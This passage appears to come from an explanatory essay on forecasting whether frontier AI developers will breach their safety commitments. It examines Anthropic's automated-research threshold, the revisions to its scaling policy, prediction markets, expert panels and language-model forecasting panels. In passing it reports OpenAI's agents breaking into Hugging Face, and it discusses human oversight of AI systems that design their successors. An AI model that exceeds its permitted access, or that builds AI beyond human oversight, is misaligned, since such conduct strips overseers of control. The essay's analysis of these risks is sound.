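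A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress also meets the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, so if a normal year brings the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, a doubled year brings roughly an 81-fold increase.

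Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

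Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which required it to disclose its risks to investors. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it twice in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until after it occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

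A day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, the company wrote that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner notes, both statements can be true, since the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. But they leave open what R should mean. A forecaster who asked whether Anthropic would meet its research threshold in 2026 should resolve the question as yes. If she asked whether a released model would meet it, the answer on 10 November was still no.

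### What meeting the threshold required

The policy didn't require Anthropic to halt when it met the threshold. The company's own plan at this point is to:

- fund ambitious research into security;
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats;
- assess its models' alignment systematically;
- become better than its bug bounty participants at finding ways around its safeguards;
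- report on all of this, with outside review.

The policy also recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry, such as protecting models from theft even by states, but Anthropic does not commit to following them on its own. An earlier post by thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the third version of the policy a plan of action and not a set of commitments.

Anthropic commits to delay only if it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the threshold, and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It would then delay development and deployment as needed until it had a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. Anthropic may never have such evidence, since OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

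It is also uncertain whether the announcement triggered the stricter rule on outside review. That rule applies when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. A strict reader could argue that the threshold has been met and the rule should apply to the next report, while a lenient reader could answer that Anthropic has not yet named a model that crossed it. The next report may settle the question, and it is due by February 2027 because the policy requires one every three to six months.

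By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that on 5 November co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report in the coming weeks on where the company stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. Amodei wrote in his November essay that independent evaluators had begun working inside the company.

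UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was considering changes to the policy to keep humans in control of how it develops its models. In the same filing, the company wrote that it did not currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic could turn that statement into a clear rule against doing so, and compliance with that rule would be easier to forecast than compliance with the current plan.

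### Filling in the tree for Anthropic

Once Anthropic announced it had met the threshold, R and D were both 1, and the chance of failure became N × G. With the illustrative inputs from earlier, that would be 12% in the calm story and 36% in the race.

Those numbers overstate the chance of a breach, because going ahead without the recommended safeguards usually doesn't breach Anthropic's policy. The tree needs a fifth probability, the chance that the clause on delay applies. If that is 10%, again for illustration, the chance of a breach falls to 1.2% in the calm story and 3.6% in the race. These lower numbers mostly reflect how little the policy forbids, since the public could still be exposed to the same models with the same safeguards.

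It is harder to decide whether Anthropic missed a crossing in the summer. If the July models did cross the threshold, almost four months passed before the announcement. But under the policy's wording, the threshold is met when Anthropic determines that it is, so no crossing can go unrecognised. A forecaster who wants to count such cases needs resolution criteria that name another judge, such as a reviewer with access to the private report. As of July, that judge would probably have found no crossing, since Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned that way. In November, however, Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, had the impression from reading the finished assessment and the policy that the threshold had already been crossed.

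Anthropic's November admission that it had missed earlier accelerations is more useful for estimating D because it describes something that happened. The October wording was weak evidence, since companies fill these filings with warnings about what might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic didn't disclose how many accelerations it had missed, how large they were or how late it noticed them, and missing an acceleration isn't the same as missing a threshold. Even so, a forecaster who had put D at 80% for this threshold should lower it. Reducing it to 50% in the calm story would raise the chance of failure from 10.6% to 15.6%.

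Better measurement would help only a limited amount. METR had 11 weeks of unusual access, and its interval still runs from 1.5 to 2.8, with the threshold's factor of two well inside it. The policy also compares progress with a somewhat different baseline. The threshold lets Anthropic act on what it expects instead of waiting for proof that might come too late, but outsiders then have to trust forecasts they mostly can't see.

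### Missing branches and false precision

People are bad at noticing what a tree leaves out. In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a tree diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked how likely each was. Some people got a version with several major causes removed. They should have moved all the missing probability to "all other problems", but moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

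The four-step tree uses the same N whether or not the developer notices the crossing, but a developer that hasn't noticed has less reason to finish its safeguards. If N is 80% in that branch instead of 40%, the calm total rises from 10.6% to 15.4%. The tree also allows for only one decision. If a developer faces the same choice three times in a year, with an independent 30% chance of going ahead each time, it has a 66% chance of going ahead at least once. That change alone would raise the calm total to 17.4%.

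The tree also lacks a branch for the developer revising its promise. If the developer would rewrite the promise in half the cases where it would otherwise knowingly break it, the total for the calm scenario falls to 7.7%, even though the public gets the same models. The tree treats safeguards as either ready or not, but a developer could sincerely believe that a filter works and attackers could still get past it within a week. The tree also has no branch for someone stealing the model before the developer makes any decision.

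Adding every possible branch may not improve the forecast. Seven steps that each have a 70% chance multiply to 8%, so a forecaster can make almost any failure look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and overlooking that they are related. She can also raise the estimate by listing more ways to fail. A tree with four or five steps is easier to check, and each step should have its own evidence.

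The decimals in these examples make the arithmetic easier to follow, but they would mislead in a real forecast. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed Rasmussen's method for nuclear plants but concluded that his error ranges were too narrow. Part of the core at Three Mile Island melted the following year. Rasmussen's team had decades of records on pumps and pipes, while a forecaster studying AI developers has only a few risk reports and some informed guesses. With the illustrative inputs, she should be no more precise than "around one in five, and much higher in a race." If she wouldn't bet at those odds, she should check the tree for a missing branch or an input she doesn't believe.

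## Estimating from the judgement of forecasters and experts

A forecaster can also estimate the probability by asking other people. In early 2025, a contributor to an online forum on AI risk wanted to ask whether AI companies would break explicit commitments in their safety frameworks. The answers would show how much people trusted the companies and, once the outcome was known, which ways of reasoning had worked best.

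The frameworks turned out to be too vague. Google DeepMind listed safeguards that it "may" apply. OpenAI promised to "focus our efforts" on the safety problems if a model reached its Critical threshold, without explaining what that involved. Anthropic promised enough security to make it "unlikely" that non-state attackers could steal its model weights, but didn't define how unlikely or say who would judge.

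The contributor proposed four other questions instead. One was whether the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors would fill every seat it was entitled to by the end of 2025, with two directors who had expertise in AI safety or security. Two more were whether American law would, by the end of 2028, require companies to pass outside tests before releasing a model above a capability threshold, and whether it would require those tests to cover intentional deception.

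The fourth question came closest to the original idea. Its condition is that by the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has developed a model that would, if tested, reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for biological, chemical and similar weapons. Forecasters would then estimate the chance that at least one company with such a model reneges on a material commitment by the end of 2027. The draft rules favour the company in doubtful cases, but they count weakening a commitment as reneging on it, so the estimate would not distinguish revisions from breaches. The condition is also hard to verify, because a company may never run the test.

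The large public forecasting sites don't appear to have hosted any question on whether a developer will breach its framework. Their questions about pauses, outside testing and thresholds are indirect evidence at best.

### Why ask people

Each of the other methods uses only part of the evidence. A count of past failures would not have changed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, since the break-in wasn't in itself a broken promise. Using the go-ahead rule requires knowing payoffs that nobody outside the company has seen, and an event tree leaves out any branches its author forgot. A forecaster or expert can consider all of the available evidence, including a resignation or a change of wording in a company's announcements.

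A forecaster can also decide how much weight to give each method. The earlier estimates of the probability that a developer breaches a halting rule ranged from 2% to 29%, mostly depending on how closely halting a model resembles cutting emissions. No formula can determine how close that resemblance is, so even a forecaster who distrusts judgement has to use it here.

Some people forecast well. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events. The winning team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, found that its best 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, mostly stayed accurate from one year to the next. They tended to start from a base rate, adjust it for the details of the case, and then revise their forecast often, in small steps.

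Formulas also have a long record of beating experts. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared statistical formulas with the judgement of clinicians, for example on which prisoners would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. But researchers had fitted those formulas to many similar cases with known outcomes, and nobody has a comparable set of cases in which an AI developer had to decide whether to halt. A formula may well beat a panel of experts at predicting late safety reports, which are common enough to count.

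### Forecasts of pauses and outside tests

Metaculus is a website that combines probability forecasts from volunteers. In September 2023, *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models...* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked Metaculus users whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because it had detected dangerous capabilities. Fifty-two people made forecasts, and the answer was no for all three companies.

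A Metaculus question from March 2024, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all...* (2024), set a higher bar. It asked whether any of the three would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. When 81 people had answered, the median forecast was 4% and the mean was 6.7%. The probability was 2.5% in June 2025, with 85 forecasters, and 0.1% by October. No such announcement came to light before the deadline.

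OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 came after the Metaculus question's deadline. It might not have qualified even with a later deadline, because the question required a pause on every training run above a certain size. OpenAI paused only reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The pause's length wouldn't have mattered under the rules of Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs...*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site.

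Looser wording led to higher probabilities. In February 2025, Manifold's users gave OpenAI a 16% chance of voluntarily pausing its capabilities research before 2027. Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money, offered a contract that pays one dollar if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses developing or training any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons, under the rules in its *AIPAUSE*. The contract's price in cents is roughly the percentage chance of a payout. On 8 June 2026, the chance of such a pause before 2027 was 13%, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons...*. OpenAI's pause ten weeks later appears to meet these rules.

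One surprise doesn't show that 13% was too low, since events with that probability happen about one time in eight. But none of these numbers estimates the probability of a failure. A developer that pauses may be keeping a promise, and a developer may not pause only because none of its models reached a threshold. To estimate the probability of a failure from the probability of a pause, a forecaster would also need the probability that a rule requires a pause.

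Forecasts about outside testing also don't directly measure broken commitments. In *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation...*, sandman (2025) asked Metaculus users about outside tests for dangerous capabilities. They put the chance of a release without such tests at 51% in June 2025 and 60% that October, when 49 people had answered. A single release by any company would be enough for a yes, even if that company had never promised outside tests.

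Forecasters at least distinguish between companies, which a pooled base rate can't do. In Metaculus' *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior...* (2024), forecasters at one point gave Google DeepMind a 50% chance of such an evaluation before 2026, Meta 14% and xAI 11%.

### The dispute over ASL-3

Anthropic's framework formerly sorted AI systems into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, covered systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomous capabilities. In April 2025, 27 traders in the Manifold market *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3...* put the chance of such an announcement that year at 72%. The market's creator required Anthropic to make the claim clearly and "without hedging".

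In May, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. The creator of the Manifold question told users that the answer would be yes the next morning unless anyone objected. Someone objected because Anthropic had written that it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold, and had activated the safeguards as a precaution because it couldn't rule this out. The creator agreed that this was hedging and put off the decision. By October, 36 traders had the probability of yes at 89%.

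Another user had asked nearly the same question in Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3...*, whose resolution depended on Anthropic's definition of ASL-3 and not on an announcement. That market had 60 traders and resolved yes on 23 May.

The 89% therefore partly measured what traders expected the creator to decide. A market on OpenAI's halt rule would have had the same problem with Astra in August 2026.

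### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how good a forecast was. If p is the probability and o is the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is

> (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

In Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement...* (2023), 58 forecasters gave a 10% chance that three or more labs would jointly commit to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026* records that the answer was no, so the forecast's squared error is 0.01. A forecast of 2% would have scored 0.0004 and one of 30% would have scored 0.09. If the labs had made the commitment, forecasts of 2%, 10% and 30% would have scored 0.96, 0.81 and 0.49. Kalshi's forecast of 13% scores 0.76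 if OpenAI's August pause counts.

A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is 10% and reports p, her expected score is 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p is 10%.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also shows why averaging forecasts helps. Suppose one person says 10% and another says 50%. If the event happens, their scores are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, while a combined forecast of 30% scores 0.49. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.13 and the combined forecast scores 0.09. Either way, the combined forecast beats their average score by 0.04. It may still do worse than the better of the two forecasters, but nobody knows in advance who that will be.

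Rare events make skill hard to detect. Suppose the true chance is 10% on each of a series of independent questions, and one forecaster always says 10% while an overconfident one always says 2%. After five questions, the overconfident forecaster has a 59% chance of having the better score, because that is the chance that none of the events has happened. The overconfident forecaster's chance of being ahead falls to 39% after 20 questions and to 6% after about 100.

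A weather forecaster gets that many results in a few months. Someone who forecasts whether developers will obey their halting rules may get one or two a year, and sandman's question won't be resolved until January 2030. Disputes like the one over ASL-3 also make the results unreliable, and if a breach stays secret, everyone who said it wouldn't happen will be scored as correct. Organisers therefore mostly have to choose forecasters by their record on other subjects, such as elections and wars. It is uncertain how well that skill carries over to AI companies, and the contributor who proposed the four questions was sceptical that it would.

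### How expert elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. Its best-known form is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In this method, experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, then answer again.

A newer version is the IDEA protocol, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues used it in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) for one of the nine cyberattack models described earlier, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. With so few experts, their selection can affect the result as much as any later step in the protocol.

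The experts first worked alone. For each item they gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two bounds. They also wrote down their reasons. People tend to give ranges that are too narrow when asked for a set confidence level, such as 90%, and letting them choose the level should reduce this error. The model had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert.

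Superforecasters then led an online discussion of the points on which the experts disagreed. Discussion can reveal that two experts know different things or have read the question differently. Afterwards, each expert privately gave a second set of estimates. Answering privately lets experts change their minds without backing down in front of colleagues, or keep an unpopular view without defending it again.

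Murray and colleagues combined the answers by giving every expert equal weight. Each run of their simulation picked one expert at random and used only that expert's numbers. If an expert was pessimistic about several factors, those pessimistic estimates were therefore used together.

The study also showed that expert judgement can be uneven. Experts whose answers are far from the group's should usually give wider uncertainty ranges. Murray and colleagues measured this tendency as a correlation for each expert, and it varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline in the briefing, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet.

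Organisers can weight experts by performance instead of equally. In the risk analyst Roger Cooke's method, experts also answer test questions whose answers the organisers know. For each one, they give a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Experts get more weight if their ranges contain the truth about that often and are narrow enough to be informative.

Weighting experts by how well they answer test questions doesn't always change the combined estimate much. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that in a study of 22 experts on sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, the performance-weighted and equal-weighted estimates were close for a high-warming forecast for 2050. A further difficulty for AI commitments is that test questions with known answers will mostly concern late reports, and an expert who does well on those may know little about how executives decide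 whether to halt a model.

### A panel for one promise

A reporting deadline would make a good first trial because the result comes quickly. A small panel could estimate the chance that Anthropic publishes its next Risk Report late. The report is due by February 2027, and for simplicity the organisers would set the deadline at 28 February. They would count a redacted report as published.

The panel might have seven members: two people who have reviewed safety frameworks, a former employee of an AI developer who no longer owns shares in the company, a securities lawyer, a compliance manager from the drug industry, and two forecasters with strong records. Current staff and investors would stay off the panel but could answer its factual questions. All panel members would get the same briefing, covering the policy's text, its past revisions, the dates of earlier reports, and the industry's record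 of late reports.

Each member would divide 100% among three outcomes: Anthropic publishes on time, misses the date without having changed the promise, or changes the promise before the date. This counts missed deadlines separately from revised promises. Members would also give the lowest and highest plausible probability for each outcome and explain their reasons.

Suppose the first estimates of the probability of a missed deadline are 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 8%, 10% and 40%. The facilitator asks the people who gave the lowest and highest estimates to explain their reasoning. The lawyer, who gave 40%, argues that a company preparing to sell shares will have lawyers check every sentence about risk. The others hadn't thought of this. The former employee replies that the company plans for such checks months ahead, which the lawyer hadn't known. In the second round, the estimates are 5%, 6%, 8%, 10%,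 12%, 15% and 28%.

The equal-weighted average is now 12%, and the median has risen from 5% to 10%. If the two members with the highest estimates had done well enough on test questions to receive 25% of the weight each, with 10% for each of the others, the weighted average would be 15%. The organisers could report "about one in eight" and publish the individual answers, since the spread from 5% to 28% is also informative. All these numbers are illustrative.

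The organisers would know the outcome by March. One result wouldn't show whether the panel was accurate, but a panel that made a forecast for every reporting deadline of every large developer could build a track record within a few years. A panel on halting rules would follow the same steps with much less evidence.

Time and expense are serious obstacles. According to Lorenz and Fritz, experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour, and a Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. A developer can release several models and rewrite its framework in that time.

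### Insiders

A developer's own staff know the most about its promises. They may know that a filter doesn't work, that someone cut a test short, or that executives have already chosen a release date. Outsiders can only guess at these things, which determine whether safeguards will be ready and whether the company will go ahead without them.

Staff also have the most at stake. They may own shares, worry about their jobs or have signed confidentiality agreements, and those who believe in the company's mission may honestly underestimate the chance that it breaks its commitments. A former employee who left in anger could overestimate it. A partial remedy is to ask insiders only for facts, such as which safeguards are finished, and have people with less at stake estimate the probability.

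Prediction markets let insiders bet anonymously and profit from being right, which might avoid the problem but also gives them a reason to leak or exploit secrets. Kalshi's contract on pauses bars employees of the companies and anyone else with material non-public information, which makes it fairer but removes the best-informed traders. Norms on play-money sites are less settled. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* quotes a trader who had signed a statement on AI risk before its release, but waited until it was public and then bet immediately.

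Some traders can also bring about the event they bet on. CBS News' *Kalshi pauses Trump "mention markets" in response to CFTC order* reports that a White House teleprompter operator made more than $100,000 from bets tied to the president's speeches. The American regulator warned of "a heightened risk of manipulation" when a contract depends on conduct by one person that others may be unable to verify. A contract on whether a developer secretly breached a safety commitment would have the same weakness, because a few executives would decide the outcome and might be the only people who knew it.

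A company could also bet that it will keep its own commitments, to look trustworthy. This would cost little in a market as small as those on ASL-3, which had a few dozen traders.

### Panels of language models

Language models could make forecasts from a company's internal records without having a financial stake in the company. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes giving them read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. They would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one to twelve months, and a high enough probability would trigger regulation, most naturally a pause. The models would run in a sealed environment and release only their probabilities, with an explanation for regulators. Because a developer could hide files from the models, the paper also proposes audits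 and heavy penalties for concealment. The same arrangement could estimate the chance that a developer will break a safety commitment, although the paper doesn't suggest this.

In Abaluck's comparison of Brier scores, the best AI models still forecast worse than superforecasters and about as well as the median member of the public. The comparison is indirect, because the human forecasts date from July 2024 and the newer models answered different questions in 2025 and 2026. Abaluck linked the two periods through two models that had both answered some of the same questions.

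Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could replace an entire Delphi panel. They gave five copies of a model different personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each copy produced an estimate, a range and its reasons. Another copy summarised the answers anonymously, and the panel then revised its answers.

Nobody can observe the true probability of most cyberattacks, so Lorenz and Fritz first tested their language-model panels on benchmark scores, which can be checked. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed a panel the other agents' scores and asked it to estimate the missing one in a single round. Estimates from panels running on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores and missed by about five percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other scores missed by 12 to 20 points.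 When Lorenz and Fritz also hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell to between −0.40 and 0.30, so the panels had evidently used prior information about each agent as well as patterns in the scores.

Their ranges were much less reliable. Depending on the benchmark, they contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time.

The AI panels gave probabilities close to those of human panels. In an earlier study of how AI might help attackers develop malware, two human panels had differed from each other by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by 5 points, and Claude's by 12.8. On the ransomware model of Murray and colleagues, the AI panels were again close to the human experts on probabilities, but they diverged on open-ended numbers such as the number of attackers.

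The AI panels also greatly underestimated the size of ransom payments. When Lorenz and Fritz read the panels' reasoning, they found that most members had multiplied the typical payment by the chance that a victim pays, although the question was meant to cover only victims who pay. A clearer version of the question closed most of the gap, and the panel could answer it immediately, whereas a human panel would have had to meet again. Reading the reasoning of a panel on OpenAI's promises could similarly show, for example, that half its members had counted trial access as a release.

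However, agreement within an AI panel is weak evidence that its estimate is right. Different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average before discussion and only 0.5 afterwards, while the same persona on different models still differed by 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are closer to one opinion than to five, so a panel should use models from several companies. This would also avoid relying on Claude alone to judge Anthropic, or GPT alone to judge OpenAI.

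The benchmark results probably overstate how well these panels would forecast company conduct. On two of the three benchmarks, a panel estimating one agent's score could see the scores of about 20 others. A panel estimating whether OpenAI will withhold a finished model would have only two or three earlier decisions to work from. Lorenz and Fritz also found that AI and human panels diverged most when they had to extrapolate furthest.

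### A 78% forecast about Anthropic

FutureSearch, a company that offers AI-generated forecasts, has published one related to safety commitments. *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination...* puts the probability of this happening before 21 May 2027 at 78%. The answer is yes if Anthropic either formally states that a model has crossed one of its next thresholds or activates equivalent safeguards. Those thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

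Anthropic's filing of 10 November doesn't count, because in it the company said it had met the research threshold but didn't name a model. FutureSearch expects the question to resolve yes through an announcement that Anthropic has activated new safeguards. Anthropic's roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for comprehensive monitoring of its own development work, and the Risk Report due around February would be a natural place to announce it. FutureSearch thinks the weapons and cyber thresholds are less likely to lead to a yes, because Anthropic's latest models still fall short of both. The main reasons for doubt are that the report could be late and that Anthropic could describe new safeguards as progress on its roadmap without saying it has activated them.

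FutureSearch's reasoning is clear enough to check, and one step looks too strong. It treats the new safeguards as mandatory once the research threshold is met, but Anthropic's policy presents them largely as a plan. Missing a roadmap date would not break a binding rule, so the deadlines are weaker evidence than they appear. The forecast also depends on what counts as activating a safeguard, and Manifold's users disagreed about a similar question over ASL-3.

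Forecasters were far less confident a year earlier, in December 2025, when traders on Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4...* gave a 55% chance of Anthropic reaching that level before July 2029. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because FutureSearch's question accepts equivalent safeguards and Anthropic has since changed its framework. But much of the difference probably comes from the November filing, which traders could not have seen in 2025.

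The 78% is the probability that a threshold or its safeguards will come into effect, not the probability that Anthropic will fail. The most likely way for the question to resolve yes is for Anthropic to put safeguards in place, which is roughly the opposite of a failure. To estimate the chance of a determination followed by a breach, a forecaster has to multiply the 78% by the chance of a breach given a determination. The result is 1.6% if that chance is 2%, and 23% if it is 30%.

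## Does rewriting a promise count as failing it?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 and dropped its general promise to stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Anthropic said it hadn't yet reached the thresholds where that promise would have been hardest to keep. A forecaster who counts only breaches would leave this change out, but counting it and others like it as failures could double her estimate.

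### Anthropic's policy before and after

Anthropic described version 2.2 as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under that version, if a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready, Anthropic would first try quicker measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the model's weights to an isolated network. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It expected to need these harsher steps rarely.

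In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model needs safeguards that aren't ready | Use equivalent interim measures, or else withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models until security is ready | No general duty to stop. Explain in a Risk Report why the benefits justify the risk |
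| A model can help amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons | Apply ASL-3 safeguards | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
| AI dramatically speeds up AI research | Have security that can stop states from stealing the model, at minimum | Carry out a list of safety projects. Security against states is a recommendation for the industry |
| Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close rivals can show that they have contained the risk | Same duties as in any other situation | Delay if necessary, either to contain the risk or to match the rivals' safety |

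In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the change as a shift in Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if its rivals were lax. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and adopts stricter ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The safeguards already in place stayed the same.

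The difference began to matter in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. Under the current policy, Anthropic responds with a plan. Under version 2.2, it would have had to stop unless its security could keep out state-backed thieves. However, progress in 2026 may not have been fast enough to meet version 2.2's threshold, which was roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) within a year.

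### Exceptions for careless rivals

A footnote in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate. According to Williams and Freund, the original 2023 policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version.

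In February, Anthropic amended its policy instead of using the exception. It wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen. Amending the policy required the board's approval after consultation with the trust that appoints some of the directors. Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to publish any change before it took effect and to log the differences. Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day it took effect, and in the log it described the new version as a comprehensive rewrite and linked to a summary. A very strict reader could count the timing and the log entry as lapses, but the policy clearly allowed amendments.

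The clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards is narrower than Anthropic's old exception. It applies only after a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI must stay more protective than that rival. Anthropic's exception could apply before a rival had released anything, and it had no such requirement.

If OpenAI used the clause as written, it would neither breach nor revise its commitment. But OpenAI added the clause in its April 2025 update, which a forecaster could count as a revision. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both the clause and another change in that update, which made testing for disinformation voluntary.

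### The case for allowing revisions

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, always expected the policy to change. He hoped the first version would push companies to build safeguards and give lawmakers tested rules to copy. A voluntary pause by one company was never a core goal. Anthropic (2026) similarly calls the policy a "living document" and credits it with some success. The policy led the company to build better filters against weapons requests, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and governments later began to require them.

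A second argument is that a lone halt may not make the world safer. Futurism reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace, while more careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is plausible, but Kaplan's wording is too strong. In Gan's race model, the risk of catastrophe fell from 75% to 57% when one developer slowed down alone, though that result depends on guessed inputs.

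The old policy may also have distorted Anthropic's judgement by creating the pressure Karnofsky described to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities. If he is right, removing the promise to pause should make Anthropic less likely to cross a threshold without recognising it. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold, which no longer required it to halt. This fits his argument, but we can't tell from one announcement what the company would have done under the old policy.

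Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer the third, because using the exception would have given the company a reason to claim that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Anthropic mentions a fourth option, defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply. In that case, a forecaster who counted only breaches would have recorded no failures.

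### The case for counting them as failures

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts much of this but still thinks that Anthropic broke important promises. In his view, people relied on them, and breaking them has made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He gives the company credit for announcing the change in advance, which he considers more honest than quietly breaking the rule later. But he thinks a good reason for abandoning a promise doesn't undo the harm of having made it. He quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic, who thinks that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should still hold the company accountable.

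The two sides disagree most about what readers could reasonably have understood the promise to mean. Anthropic had reserved the right to make changes, but Mowshowitz argues that the old exception read like a provision for emergencies, and that nobody would have taken it to mean that Anthropic would hold back only if its rivals did. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave the impression that its commitment was binding and failed to correct that impression. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression, but he has seen few specific examples of people who made important plans because of the promise.

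The timing also supports the critics, because Anthropic dropped the promise when keeping it could soon have halted or severely limited its development. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without Anthropic pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

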